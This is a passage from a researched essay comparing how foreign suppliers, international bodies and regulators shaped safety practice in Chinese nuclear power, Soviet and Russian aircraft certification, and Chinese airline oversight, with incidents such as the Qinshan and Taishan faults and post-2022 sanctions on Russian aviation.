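Hong Kong's influence is easier to see in the events that began in September 1987, when the builders stopped work on the first reactor's foundation because they had left out some steel reinforcement bars. Hansard (1987) records a British minister telling Parliament that 316 of more than 14,500 bars were missing. A briefing in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Daya Bay nuclear power station project* (1987) shows that the builders had put in only 260 of the 576 inclined starter bars in the design, so more than half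 of that kind were missing.

According to Hansard's *Daya Bay Power Plant* (1987), the contractor had misread the drawings and the quality checks had been too weak to catch the mistake. Engineers put extra steel in the next layer of concrete, and work resumed after more than 50 days. Clifford (2011), in *A nuclear industry wake-up call*, writes that the fault became public only because CLP insisted. His account of the fault itself is unreliable, since he says workers discovered it after building the containment vessel, when they were still on the foundation. But his claim about CLP is plausible, because CLP had to sell the electricity to the people who had signed the petition.

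### A rulebook written just before the reactors

China began collecting other countries' nuclear safety laws in 1982 and consulted the IAEA's codes and guides as it wrote its own, according to the Chinese Government's *The National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998). It set up the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) in 1984. In 1986 the NNSA issued codes on plant siting, design and operation, and rules on quality assurance. A company needed the NNSA's permission to start building, to load the first fuel and to operate.

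American officials began helping in 1981, and Pan describes the United States as building China's regulatory capacity "nearly from scratch". By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American national laboratories. Some then took senior posts in China and brought American practices with them. This is very close to the process Haas described, in which experts carry shared beliefs into government. It also suited both governments, since China wanted reactors and the United States wanted China to accept controls on the spread of nuclear weapons before American companies could sell it reactors.

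The NNSA could apply its new codes to Daya Bay from the start. Applying them to Qinshan was harder, because Chinese engineers had designed it before the codes existed, using foreign standards as a reference. The NNSA reviewed the design afterwards, and IAEA teams visited the plant before and after it started up. In June 1998 the government told the other parties to the nuclear safety convention that operating experience and several reviews showed that the safety of continued operation was "guaranteed".

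The next month Qinshan's operators found damage beneath the reactor core. They had been having trouble inserting some of the instruments that measure conditions in the core, so they sent a camera to look underneath. Of the 33 columns that guide the instruments, 23 were damaged, and loose pieces had worn the lining of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the damage to the force of the cooling water during normal operation, which means the design was at fault. Ding and Li also report damage to the fuel rods.

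Qinshan had appeared to be running well. In 1997 it produced 81 per cent of its possible output, about the same as one of Daya Bay's reactors and well above the other's 71 per cent. The IAEA's visits were not meant to catch a design fault, because the agency describes such a mission as neither a regulatory inspection nor a design review.

The operator asked for foreign advice in October 1998 and then hired Westinghouse to carry out a recovery plan. Westinghouse's engineers turned the damaged assembly upside down to reach the broken parts, which nobody had done before, and fitted thicker columns with larger bolts. They finished in June 1999, eight days early. In May 1999, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a congressional committee had accused China of stealing warhead designs. The repair did not stall, which suggests that cooperation on safety did not simply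 follow relations between the two governments. The operator needed its reactor repaired and Westinghouse had a contract to fulfil, so both had strong reasons to finish the work.

The repair also mattered outside China. Pakistan's Chashma plant, which opened soon afterwards, followed Qinshan's design and used mostly Chinese equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Growth in China*.

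### Visits and scores

China went on to buy reactors from almost every supplier. Canada supplied the third phase of Qinshan and trained Chinese engineers at its Gentilly 2 plant. Tianwan got Russian reactors, Sanmen and Haiyang got American Westinghouse AP1000s, and Taishan, in Guangdong, got two very large French EPRs. Each supplier had its own design rules, so the NNSA had a lot to learn but could also compare approaches. It learned from other regulators too. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2026 that when European regulators found defects in the EPRs under construction in Finland and France, the NNSA stopped work at Taishan to test for the same faults. Pan notes that China built the first AP1000s and that the lessons helped the American builders of the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

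Ding and Li make the case for WANO, counting 29 WANO reviews in China in 2016–2018 against three IAEA missions. China was opening several new reactors a year, so many of the 29 were probably the useful reviews done before startup. But the count measures WANO's effort, not what the plants changed afterwards, which WANO does not publish.

As evidence of results, Ding and Li cite Chinese plants' scores on WANO's indicators since 2008. The scores of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the second-largest state operator, are high. In January 2022 it expected 19 of its reactors to get full marks for 2021 on WANO's composite index (China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks on WANO* (2022)). The 19 include reactors of Chinese, Canadian, Russian and American design, so the scores can't be attributed to a single supplier. The original Qinshan reactor is not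 among them, but one year's list is weak evidence.

These data have two weaknesses as evidence of WANO's influence. They start in 2008, when Daya Bay had been running for 14 years, so they cannot separate that influence from the effects of the French training or the first safety codes. And because 19 reactors can score full marks, the index is no longer much use for judging which of them is safest. The definitions also left room for doubt. When staff at Qinshan volunteered to try out a new WANO monitoring system in 2020, they wrote a manual in Chinese so that everyone would measure the same things in the same way, as they explain in WANO's *Pursue Excellence and Exceed Limits for a Brighter Future*.

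The slowdown after Fukushima, a simpler explanation for the good results, probably helped most with the design of plants then being built. In 2011 China froze approvals of new plants and ordered safety reviews of those under construction. Taishan got better backup power and flood protection, and inspectors everywhere got time to catch up. If the pause had been the main cause of the good results, they should have worsened once construction picked up again. But CNNC's high scores came in the middle of China's expansion from 32 reactors in 2016 to 59 in 2025.

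IAEA teams reviewed China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, in 2010, returned in 2016 to check on progress and did another full review in July 2025. The latest team's leader, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, called the NNSA strong, competent and independent (IAEA, 2025). The team also wanted a documented method for planning inspections, a programme for overseeing safety culture, and quicker updating of Chinese rules to match the IAEA's. It worried that the NNSA would not find enough staff to keep pace with the industry, which had another 32 reactors under construction.

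The NNSA is only partly independent. It is separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, unlike Soviet inspectors for most of the RBMK's history. But the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to China* (2016) records that it is part of the environment ministry, and the companies it regulates belong to the same state. It cannot defy a political decision to build faster, and no Chinese court or newspaper is likely to take its side. It also lacked a dedicated law for most of its existence. The government was already awaiting approval of an atomic energy act in 1998, but the Nuclear Safety Law was not passed until 2017.

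Foreign suppliers deserve the most credit for the standard at which China started, because they provided the designs and trained the first operators. Their influence cannot explain how Chinese companies maintained good results across dozens of reactors that they increasingly built themselves. WANO and the NNSA both worked to maintain those results in the same plants at the same time, and there is too little public evidence to divide the credit between them.

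### Who disclosed the fault at Taishan

In 2018 the United States restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft of technology and possible military use. Under the new policy, the government would by default refuse any transfer to China General Nuclear (CGN), the state company that runs Daya Bay and Taishan, though it would still generally approve parts for existing projects (Nuclear Energy Institute's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*). American prosecutors had charged CGN in 2016 with illegally acquiring nuclear know-how.

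The fuel problem at Taishan became public because of these restrictions. In late May 2021 Framatome told the US Department of Energy about a possible problem at the plant's first reactor. On 3 June it formally requested a waiver so that it could help, according to Nuclear Engineering International. CNN obtained Framatome's letter, in which the company warned of an "imminent radiological threat" and accused the Chinese regulator of raising the radiation limits outside the plant to avoid a shutdown (WTOP's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021)). American officials did not think the plant was in crisis. CGN responded that radiation levels around Taishan were normal and did not mention any leak (Roxburgh 2021).

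On 16 June the NNSA gave the first useful figures, saying that about five of the more than 60,000 sealed metal fuel rods in the core had probably cracked, letting radioactive gases into the cooling water (World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*). The NNSA denied raising any limit on radiation outside the plant and said the limit in question was for gas in the reactor's cooling water.

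A few leaking rods are a fairly ordinary fault, and the letter's language was probably stronger than the danger justified. CGN and EDF, which owned 30 per cent of the plant, had the same reactor and comparable limits, but they disagreed about when to shut down. EDF said in July that the readings were within Taishan's limits and that those limits were consistent with international practice. It also said that under its own procedures in France, it would have shut the reactor down to stop the damage getting worse. CGN shut the reactor down at the end of the month, and it stayed off for about a year.

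Taishan had also had operating problems before that, despite French involvement. EDF had assigned 200 engineers to the plant and trained its operators, officials on the project told POWER. Yet in its first year the reactor lost 428 hours (nearly 18 days) to unplanned shutdowns involving human factors, more than any other mainland reactor that had started up in the previous decade (FactWire).

No treaty obliged China to announce five cracked rods, and China classified the event as having no safety significance. But its Nuclear Safety Law has a chapter on informing the public, and the public learned of this fault from a foreign supplier's leaked letter to a foreign government. That makes it hard to trust a clean record elsewhere. Historians face the same difficulty because, as Chen and Li complain, most of the archives are inside closed nuclear companies. Disclosure to Hong Kong, at least,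 has improved somewhat. In 2026 the Guangdong authorities notified it of a small water seepage at Taishan's second reactor, following an April report of two small metal-like chips in a steam generator at the first. Prompt reports of trivial events are welcome, but they are weak evidence that a serious one would be reported as promptly.

### What survives between the United States and China

In June 2025, during a trade war, the US Department of Commerce suspended licences to sell parts for Chinese nuclear plants (Oman Observer, *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China*, 2025). The suspension affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Reuters account in Business Recorder. Parts for working reactors had been one of the main exceptions in 2018, so the suspension put at risk the kind of help that Westinghouse had given Qinshan. It was also unlikely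 to force China to change anything. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that China would develop more of its own technology (*US nuclear power export controls won't stop China*).

China no longer needs foreign suppliers as it did in 1986. It now exports reactors and has had to satisfy foreign regulators. Britain's nuclear regulator accepted the Hualong One design in February 2022 after a five-year assessment, although nobody has built one there. Two Hualong One reactors are running at Karachi, Pakistan.

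Safety contacts between the United States and China have lasted better where an international body arranges them. A month after Washington suspended the licences, an American expert and a Russian one were in Beijing with the IAEA team reviewing China's NNSA. American and Chinese executives still sit on WANO's governing board. These arrangements let each country's specialists see how the other's regulators and operators work, but they do not supply replacement parts or allow American engineers to repair Chinese reactors.

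## Soviet and Russian airliners: how far market access drove alignment

China learned much of its nuclear safety practice from the companies that sold it reactors. The Soviet Union had no such foreign supplier for airliners because it designed and built its own. The obvious reason for it to adopt Western aviation rules was access to Western markets. Aeroflot wanted to fly passengers to Western cities, and the aircraft factories wanted to sell to Western airlines. Selling aircraft to the West was much harder than flying there, because a foreign authority had to approve the whole design.

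### What ICAO requires of an aircraft

A standard adopted by the ICAO Council takes effect unless a majority of governments object. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention lets a government depart from the standard by notifying ICAO. Governments still have a reason to comply, because Article 33 requires other countries to recognise their aircraft's airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind those certificates are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Other countries may turn away aircraft certified under weaker rules.

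Annex 8 sets the minimum standards for aircraft design but gives little detail. *Analysis of Modern Requirements for the Development of Aircraft Air Conditioning System* (Parubin and Kirpichev, 2025) lists its requirements for cabin air. Designers must guard against loss of pressure and against smoke or toxic gases, and must provide suitable conditions in the cabin. National codes supply the numbers. Part 25 of the US regulations, which covers large airliners, requires at least 0.55 pounds (a quarter of a kilogram) of fresh air a minute for each person, and a cabin pressure in normal flight no lower than the outside pressure at 8,000 feet.

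Two countries can therefore both satisfy Annex 8 with quite different codes. Many governments have avoided the problem by borrowing. According to an FAA list of national codes, Indonesia based its rules on the American ones, and Canada and Denmark used American parts directly. (The FAA is the US Federal Aviation Administration.)

Article 33 covers only visiting aircraft. Before a country's own airlines can register an aircraft of foreign design, that country's aviation authority must normally issue its own type certificate.

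For decades nobody checked whether governments enforced ICAO's standards. The FAA began doing so in 1992 for countries whose airlines flew to the United States, and airlines from a country that failed could not add flights there. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1994) reports that the FAA had assessed 30 foreign authorities by October 1994 and that the US government had announced the results. ICAO followed in the mid-1990s with voluntary, confidential assessments, the forerunners of its mandatory audits. The international audits therefore grew out of a US threat to limit access to the largest air travel market.

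### Twenty-six years outside

The Soviet Union sent a delegation to the 1944 Chicago conference but recalled it on the way. According to ICAO, the official reason was that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland would attend and had been hostile to the Soviet Union. Historians have proposed other reasons. Nicklin (2009), in *The Skies that Bind*, cites Betsy Gidwitz's view that Moscow feared an organisation in which the United States, with the most aircraft, would have the most influence. Brisson puts more weight on the country's secrecy and closed borders.

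Technical disagreement seems to have had little to do with the Soviet Union staying out of ICAO. Nicklin cites an American embassy document of 1948 that found only a few differences in practice. But because the Soviet Union was not a member, when it and the United States agreed on a New York–Moscow route in 1966, they had to include safety and operating rules that already applied between ICAO members.

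The route also brought Soviet aircraft before American inspectors. In 1967 an Ilyushin Il-62 flew to Washington to pass airworthiness and noise tests, according to Time's *Airlines Visitor from Russia*. The *Pan Am Series* on the aviation history blog JPB Transconsulting says that Soviet aircraft were too noisy, lacked some avionics and flew too fast for American holding patterns. It also repeats a rumour that Moscow did not want to hand over technical data because its airliners resembled its bombers. Aeroflot's first scheduled flight to New York arrived in July 1968.

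Aeroflot got its most prestigious Western route two years before the Soviet Union joined ICAO, so access to that market can't be the whole reason for joining. Nicklin, drawing on the New York Times, stresses hijackings. Moscow had balked at the cost of replacing equipment to meet ICAO's standards, but now wanted a say in how hijackers were dealt with. It also had a stronger fleet and less to fear from American dominance.

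The dates make it doubtful that hijacking prompted the Soviet Union to join the International Civil Aviation Organization. In the best-known Soviet case, a Lithuanian father and son forced an Aeroflot aircraft to Turkey and killed a stewardess on 15 October 1970. The Soviet Union deposited its accession papers in Washington the same day, so it had already decided to join. The Press' *May Join Air Organisation* (1967) had reported in May 1967 that Soviet membership was likely within the year, before the worldwide wave of hijackings at the end of the decade. Aeroflot's growing network abroad better explains the timing, since membership simplified every new route agreement.

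The United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971) reproduces two statements, neither about safety, that the Soviet government attached to its accession. In one it objected to the treaty's references to mandates and protectorates as colonial, and in the other it complained that the membership rules shut some states out. Brisson adds that the Soviet government filed technical differences under Article 38, such as its use of metric units. It also stayed out of a separate agreement that lets members' scheduled airlines cross one another's territory without special permission. The Soviet Union thus accepted the safety rules and kept control of the Siberian air routes, which foreign airlines later had to pay to use.

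### From state tests to a copy of Part 25

Soviet engineers had no general airworthiness code until 1967, when they issued the first edition of the NLGS, the "airworthiness norms for civil aircraft". Before that, a new design had to pass factory, state and operational tests, but engineers had no common list of requirements to test it against.

The second edition, NLGS-2, came into force in 1974. Kuznetsov and Yadrov (2025) write in *Engineering Aviation Service of the Civil Aviation* that the law followed with the Soviet air code of 1983, which allowed a new type into service only if a state commission certified that it met the norms. Maintenance practice came instead from the air force, whose engineering service the civil one copied. Only a fully serviceable aircraft could fly, a rule that was stricter on paper than the Western one. Western airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain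 faults if an approved list shows that the flight is still safe.

Exports may have encouraged the new codes. www1.ru's *Yak-40 "Iron Butt"* (2025) reports that Italy and West Germany certified the Yak-40, a small regional jet, in 1972. (Its claim that the United States also certified it is wrong, since the first American type certificate for a Russian design came in 1998.) But most Soviet airliners went to Aeroflot or allied countries, which did not ask for Western approval.

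Aircraft designed for that protected market were not necessarily dangerous. FlightGlobal reported in the mid-1990s that Aeroflot and its successors had lost only one of 108 Il-86 airliners, which was parked at Delhi when a Boeing 737 hit it. More than 900 Tupolev Tu-154s were built, and they had been involved in 21 fatal accidents. Overall comparisons with the West are unreliable because Soviet accident statistics included crop-spraying and flying clubs.

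After the Soviet Union broke up, most of its successor states set up the Interstate Aviation Committee, which took over certification and accident investigation. Its rules for large aircraft, AP-25, took effect in Russia in July 1994 and closely followed Part 25 and the European equivalent. The committee also began to certify factories and suppliers, which had seemed unnecessary because the state built, bought and operated the aircraft. Valentin Sushko, who ran the committee's aviation register, told FlightGlobal in 1997 that to have any chance of selling abroad, "we need to conform to standards and procedures normal in other countries".

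Sushko's explanation fits what changed. In *Aviation Regulations of Russia*, Chernykh and Bakiiev (2017) found that the design rules followed the American structure and even the American part numbers, unlike the rules for operating and maintaining aircraft, which Russian ministries and agencies had scattered across dozens of separate orders with their own arrangement. A foreign authority deciding whether to approve an airliner looks mainly at its design, so a would-be exporter has most reason to align the design rules. However, Chernykh and Bakiiev compared how the rules were organised, and rules organised differently can still have much the same content. They attribute the disorder to having many agencies instead of one.

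### The American evaluation of 1994

Aeroflot broke up into hundreds of airlines, which had little supervision. In March 1994 an Aeroflot Airbus crashed in Siberia after the captain let his teenage son sit at the controls, killing all 75 people on board. At least 287 people died in Russian air accidents in the first ten months of 1994, compared with 221 in all of 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At Least 26 Die in 2 Siberian Air Crashes* (1994).

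Russia was already planning a safety review, and it now invited the FAA to take part. The journalist Paul Duffy describes a commission of 33 Russians and 23 Americans that visited ten cities and inspected airlines, training centres, repair bases and control centres. They found little truth in the many stories of overloaded aircraft, but they did find that crews persistently failed to enforce cabin-safety rules. It was no longer clear which body had authority over what, and the Russian air transport department could not properly certify or oversee foreign-made aircraft.

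The commission concluded that Russia "currently minimally meets" ICAO's standards for safety oversight. It also recommended to every aviation authority the practice of a research institute in Moscow, which combined data from flight recorders to study crews' mistakes without punishing anyone.

By November 1995 the Russian department had withdrawn, suspended or declined to renew the licences of about 100 of its almost 470 airlines. Another 30 or so lost their permission to fly abroad but could keep flying within Russia. One would expect this if the main concern was foreign opinion, because an airline that was not good enough for foreign airports could still carry Russians between Russian ones. The effort also faded, and Flight International later reported American concern that changes in the Russian government were depriving the programme of resources.

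### Five years to approve a small aeroplane

The FAA and the Russians agreed to start with a simple aircraft, the Il-103 light trainer, which had an American piston engine. They hoped to move on to airliners afterwards.

An authority considering a foreign design usually follows a sequence like the one in the Brazilian government's (2005) procedures with the Interstate Aviation Committee. The manufacturer applies and briefs the authority's engineers. The two sides then agree which rules apply, record disputed points in issue papers, and review the design data until they have resolved those points. For the Il-103, the FAA also had to judge the Russian certifiers. In what Lopez calls a "shadow certification", American officials examined the design and the Russian system for approving it, and watched some of the flight tests. This took five years, compared with an average of three for a similar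 American aircraft.

Russia's unfinished aviation law was a bigger obstacle than the aircraft itself. By the end of one March in the mid-1990s, only three requests for information remained open, all fairly minor. But Russia was still rewriting its basic aviation law, and Duffy quotes the FAA's manager in Moscow as saying that "Russia must sort out its air code". The FAA could check an aircraft for itself, but it needed to know what legal powers Russian inspectors had before it could rely on them in future.

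Russia adopted a new air code in 1997, and in September 1998 Russia and the United States signed an airworthiness agreement that let each use the other's certification work for some products. The FAA certified the Il-103 that year, which, according to Aviation Week, opened the way to countries that did not recognise Russian certificates. In 1999 the Il-96T, a large freighter with American engines, became the first transport aircraft from the former Soviet Union to win FAA approval (Aviation Week, *The FAA has granted a type certificate for the Ilyushin Il-96T freighter*).

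Later approvals were easier. When Russia certified the Beriev Be-103, a six-seat amphibian, its certifiers told FlightGlobal that American approval should be "quick and easy", and that the FAA had made the offer itself. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2003, less than two years after the Russians. The comparison with the Il-103 is reasonably fair, because both were light aircraft with American engines. Much of the five years was apparently spent learning the Russian system, which the engineers did not have to repeat. This lends some support to the working-ties explanation, though nobody would have begun the work without the prospect of sales.

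The sales were disappointing:

| Aircraft | Western approval | Engines | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yak-40 | Italy and West Germany, 1972 | Soviet | A few sales in both countries |
| Il-103 | United States, 1998 | American | 23 went to South Korea's air force |
| Il-96T | United States, 1999 | American | It never entered series production |
| Be-103 | United States, 2003 | American | A handful of American sales |
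| Superjet 100 | European Union, 2012 | Franco-Russian | 22 went to a Mexican airline; an Irish one gave up its seven by 2019 |

The Superjet, a regional airliner, was the most serious attempt. Sukhoi designed it for export from the start, with an Italian partner and many Western components, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certified it a year after the Russians did. But its operators had trouble getting spare parts quickly. Meanwhile, Russian airlines were replacing Soviet aircraft with Boeings and Airbuses. They had to maintain these to the makers' instructions, often under a foreign registry's supervision, so by 2022 Western practice was reaching Russia mostly through imported aircraft.

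### After February 2022

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union and the United States banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia. EASA suspended its certificates for Russian designs, including the Superjet. Bermuda, where Russian airlines had registered hundreds of leased Boeings and Airbuses, suspended their airworthiness certificates because it could no longer be sure the planes were safe.

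In March 2022, after the European Union had ordered leasing companies to take their aircraft back, Russia passed a law that let its airlines keep them and put them on the Russian register. Many were then on two registers, which the Chicago Convention forbids. The ban is a safety measure because the country of registration is responsible for checking that an aircraft is airworthy, and when there are two, both may lack complete information about it. In June 2022 ICAO called on Russia to stop (AIN's *ICAO Calls on Russia to Cease Dual Aircraft Registration* (2022)). In September it issued a formal warning, a "significant safety concern", about Russian oversight. In October Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council.

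None of this made Russia return the aircraft. Its airlines bought parts through third countries, stripped some aircraft to keep others flying, and sent at least one Airbus to Iran for repair. Russia still had some reason to settle with the owners, who could have disputed aircraft seized at foreign airports. In September 2023 a Russian insurer paid the leasing company AerCap $645 million for 17 aircraft that Aeroflot's group had kept, which reduced the risk of seizure when they flew abroad.

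*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (McLean and Whang, 2020) argues that sanctions could make accidents less likely, because companies use their equipment less, or more likely, because they cut spending on safety. Governments can make up for the cuts by enforcing the rules, and elected ones have more reason to, since voters can remove them. The paper found that sanctions increased the damage from accidents only in nondemocracies. It covered industrial accidents in general, and aviation may differ because an airliner crash is hard to hide and even an authoritarian government has reason to fear one. The protection from reduced use also faded quickly in Russia, where airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 111 million again in 2024.

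Early accident figures did not show the expected deterioration. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, reports that accidents and fatal crashes per million departures rose in 2021 and fell in 2022. These rates combine several post-Soviet states, though Russia has by far the most flights. In a passage that Johnson's Russia List reprinted, even critics of Russian safety conceded that 2022 and 2023 were good compared with 2021.

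These figures are too small to support many conclusions. Only three of the fatal crashes in 2021, and one in 2022, involved larger aircraft. If the true risk for larger aircraft were constant at two fatal crashes a year, chance alone would produce three or more in about a third of years, and one or none in about 40 per cent. A real doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for several years. Wear and poor repairs also take time to cause a crash.

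The most serious later accidents cannot be clearly attributed to sanctions either. In July 2024 a Superjet crashed near Moscow after maintenance, killing its three crew members, and investigators found that technicians had fitted sensors incorrectly. In July 2025 an Antonov An-24 crashed in the Russian Far East, killing 48 people. The almost 50-year-old aircraft was Soviet-built and did not depend on Boeing or Airbus for parts, but sanctions have made such aircraft harder to replace.

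Russia's written rules have changed much less than its conduct. In about 2022 it approved airworthiness norms for very light aircraft that closely match the European ones, according to www1.ru's *Small Aviation in Russia Suffocated by Certification* (2025). Parubin, who works at the Sukhoi design bureau, and Kirpichev were still arguing in 2025 that Russia should bring its rules for large aircraft closer to the American and European texts, though neither market was open to Russian airliners. Russian engineers evidently think the Western rules are useful in themselves, or at least easier to copy than to replace. However, the head of the Russian aircraft manufacturers' union said in October 2025 that nobody had yet obtained a type certificate under the light-aircraft norms, because the procedures suited only heavy airliners.

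## China's airlines: what turned the accident record around

Like Russia, China broke up a state airline and then had too few inspectors for the companies that replaced it. Its accident record was terrible for several years. By the late 2000s, Chinese airlines had a lower fatal-accident rate than European or American airlines, as Fuller notes in *China's Air Safety Overhaul*. Americans had been advising the Chinese regulator since 1982, but it also had powers over airlines that the American regulator lacked.

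### The accident record

In the second half of 1992, five crashes killed 310 people in China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*, that was about a fifth of the year's deaths in civil air crashes worldwide, although China had only a small fraction of the world's air travel. State newspapers criticized the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which regulates the airlines, unusually harshly. Passenger numbers were growing by 30 per cent a year, and some airlines had made their pilots fly overtime to keep up. The CAAC's own experts blamed poor management, crews, maintenance and air traffic control, a lack of strict standards, and airlines that expanded too fast.

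Nine of the crashes since then illustrate the range of causes:

| Date | Place | Deaths | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | Nanjing | 107 | A Yak-42 failed to take off and overran the runway |
| November 1992 | Near Guilin | 141 | A throttle fault rolled a Boeing 737, and the crew reacted too late |
| June 1994 | Near Xi'an | 160 | Mechanics had swapped two autopilot connections on a Tu-154 |
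| February 1999 | Near Wenzhou | 61 | Part of a Tu-154's elevator control came loose |
| April 2002 | Busan, South Korea | 129 | The crew flew into a hill while circling to land |
| May 2002 | Off Dalian | 112 | A passenger set fire to the cabin |
| November 2004 | Baotou | 55 | Frost on the wings |
| August 2010 | Yichun | 44 | The crew descended too low in fog |
| March 2022 | Near Wuzhou | 132 | Both engines' fuel switches moved to "cutoff"; China has published no cause |

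Incidents are a more sensitive measure of safety than crashes. An accident kills or seriously injures someone, or badly damages the aircraft. An incident is a less serious event that affected safety or could have done, such as two aircraft passing too close together. In China, incidents fell from 183.3 per million flight hours in 1994 to 28.4 in 2008, a drop of almost 85 per cent. Chinese airlines now go years without a fatal crash, but even at the 2008 rate, the 13.81 million hours they expected to fly in 2024 would have produced about 390 incidents.

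Outsiders cannot easily check the incident figures, though. Airlines report many incidents themselves, to an authority that can punish them, so a stricter regulator gives them more reason not to report. The regulator has also changed its list of what counts as an incident. Finally, 1994 was a very bad year, so measuring from it makes the fall look steeper than it might from another year.

Crashes are much harder to hide, especially when the aircraft is a Boeing or an Airbus, because ICAO's rules entitle the country that built it to join the inquiry. After Baotou, Chinese airlines had no fatal crash for almost six years. The table lists seven crashes in the 12 years ending with Baotou. At that average rate, the chance of so long a gap would have been only about 4 per cent, even before allowing for the growth in traffic. So the improvement was very probably real.

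There have been too few crashes to say whether China's airlines are now safer than those of the United States. American passenger airlines had a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 that killed 50 people, and then none on that scale until January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Between those two dates, China had the Yichun crash and the 2022 crash.

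IATA (2026) gives an accident rate of 0.16 per million flights in 2025 for North Asia, where most flights are Chinese, compared with 0.98 for airlines on its audit registry worldwide. That is excellent, but it amounts to about one accident in six million flights, or roughly a year's flying in China. ICAO gave the Chinese government a score of 90.19 per cent in a 2024 audit of its safety oversight, according to the state-run Global Times, well above the world average of 69.

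### American help from 1982

In 1982 the head of the FAA invited a Chinese delegation to a five-week course on how the agency judges airworthiness. The FAA then offered paid help with writing Chinese regulations, as Kraus recounts in *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (2010), the FAA historian's account of the relationship. The FAA and its Chinese counterpart signed a memorandum on technical cooperation in March 1986, with an annex for each project. Under the first annex, American inspectors would oversee production of the MD-80 airliners that McDonnell Douglas was building with a Chinese partner in Shanghai. Later annexes covered airworthiness training, air traffic control and flight simulators.

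The agencies extended the memorandum in January 1991, while the United States still had sanctions on China over the Tiananmen Square killings. That October they signed an airworthiness agreement, which let them work out procedures for accepting each other's approval of particular products. In September 1992 a factory in Harbin applied for American certification of the Y-12, a small twin-propeller aircraft, and modified the design to meet the American rules. The FAA certified it two and a half years later, in March 1995. That was half the time the Russian Il-103 took, perhaps because the FAA had already spent a decade training Chinese certifiers.

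The Y-12 certificate did little to protect passengers on a Boeing from Guangzhou to Guilin, whose safety depended mainly on pilots, mechanics and the officials who supervised them. The FAA had trained some of those officials in the 1980s, but the joint review of China's whole airline supervision system came only after the worst crashes. In March 1997 the review team reported that the CAAC met international standards for oversight but would need more resources to keep up with growth.

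By then the Chinese regulator had resembled the American one on paper for several years. Between 1987 and 1991 the CAAC stopped running the airlines and became mainly a regulator, "modeled after the FAA", in Kraus's words. It released six airlines, and by 1994 there were 40. The worst crashes therefore came after the reform, which probably contributed to them, since new companies could buy aircraft much faster than anyone could train captains or inspectors.

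In April 2004 the US and Chinese governments and a group of American companies set up the Aviation Cooperation Program to train Chinese officials and managers. Its ten founding members included Boeing, General Electric, Honeywell and United Airlines, and by 2010 it had 42 members. The companies shared the cost with the US Trade and Development Agency, which contributed $500,000 in 2004, about $1.3 million in 2005 and $1.7 million in 2006.

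In Kraus's account, cooperation came closest to collapse over a point of law. From 2008 the US government required any country that received technical help from the FAA to indemnify the United States against resulting claims. The Chinese side was slow to reply and reluctant to accept the clause, and in July 2009 the FAA cancelled a management course. The two agencies agreed on wording in May 2010, in an annex about temporary staff postings. Chinese airlines had no fatal crash during the dispute, which suggests that they no longer depended on American training from one year to the next.

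### What American companies gained

The American side was open about its commercial motives. At the programme's launch in 2004, a US transport official said it would "increase awareness of U.S. technology, product standards, and services". Chinese officials met American suppliers at the same event, according to the US Trade and Development Agency. In 2007 the FAA opened an office in Shanghai to help the CAAC certify a Chinese regional jet, the ARJ-21. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA opens China office to foster cooperation* reported that people expected the office to boost American sales. AmCham China, the American business association, still calls membership of the programme "a rewarding investment" for companies that want to enter the Chinese market.

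Manufacturers gained most from the growth of Chinese aviation itself. China's airline fleet doubled between 1996 and 2006, to 1,039 aircraft. Fuller writes that Boeing and Airbus gave free training from the mid-1990s because they feared that unsafe airlines would eventually stall that growth. The two companies shared this commercial risk, since a crash by a Chinese airline could frighten away passengers and reduce orders for both, whichever had built the aircraft.

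The FAA also had leverage, because it could stop Chinese airlines from flying to the United States or discourage American airlines from forming partnerships with them. Fuller thinks this is partly why China welcomed the FAA's help.

### Audits and shared incident reports

IATA launched its Operational Safety Audit, known as IOSA, in 2003. Auditors from approved firms check an airline against hundreds of standards on management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin crew, ground handling, cargo and security. The airline has to correct any failings before IATA puts it on the public registry, and must pass again every two years to stay there. Airlines can rely on the registry instead of auditing every carrier whose flights they want to sell under their own name. IATA does not publish the auditors' reports.

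IATA also pools airlines' incident reports in a confidential database, with the names removed. An airline can use it to learn, for instance, whether its pilots abandon more landings than other airlines' pilots do. The database is closer to a reputation collective than the registry is, because it helps weak airlines without exposing them. But outsiders cannot tell how much Chinese airlines contribute to it or what they have learned from it.

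China adopted the audits early. Yang Yuanyuan, the head of the CAAC, had allowed IATA to audit Chinese airlines by late 2007, before IATA required all its members to pass. But the audits did not cover every airline. IATA (2015) counted 25 airlines in Greater China (including Hong Kong and Taiwan) on the IOSA registry, and urged China to use a simpler audit for operators that did not qualify for IOSA.

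In 2026, IATA listed the reasons for the region's good record, putting strong oversight by the CAAC first and IATA's own support, including its audits, last. IATA has an interest in promoting its audits, so this order is fairly good evidence that they were secondary.

### A regulator that could limit growth

China's leaders put Yang in charge of the CAAC in 2002, after the Busan and Dalian crashes. Fuller, drawing on a Wall Street Journal account, writes that they held him responsible for meeting safety goals but left the methods to him. He could shut down airlines and dismiss ineffective officials. The 2008 Beijing Olympics gave him a deadline, since a crash shortly before the Games would have been a national embarrassment.

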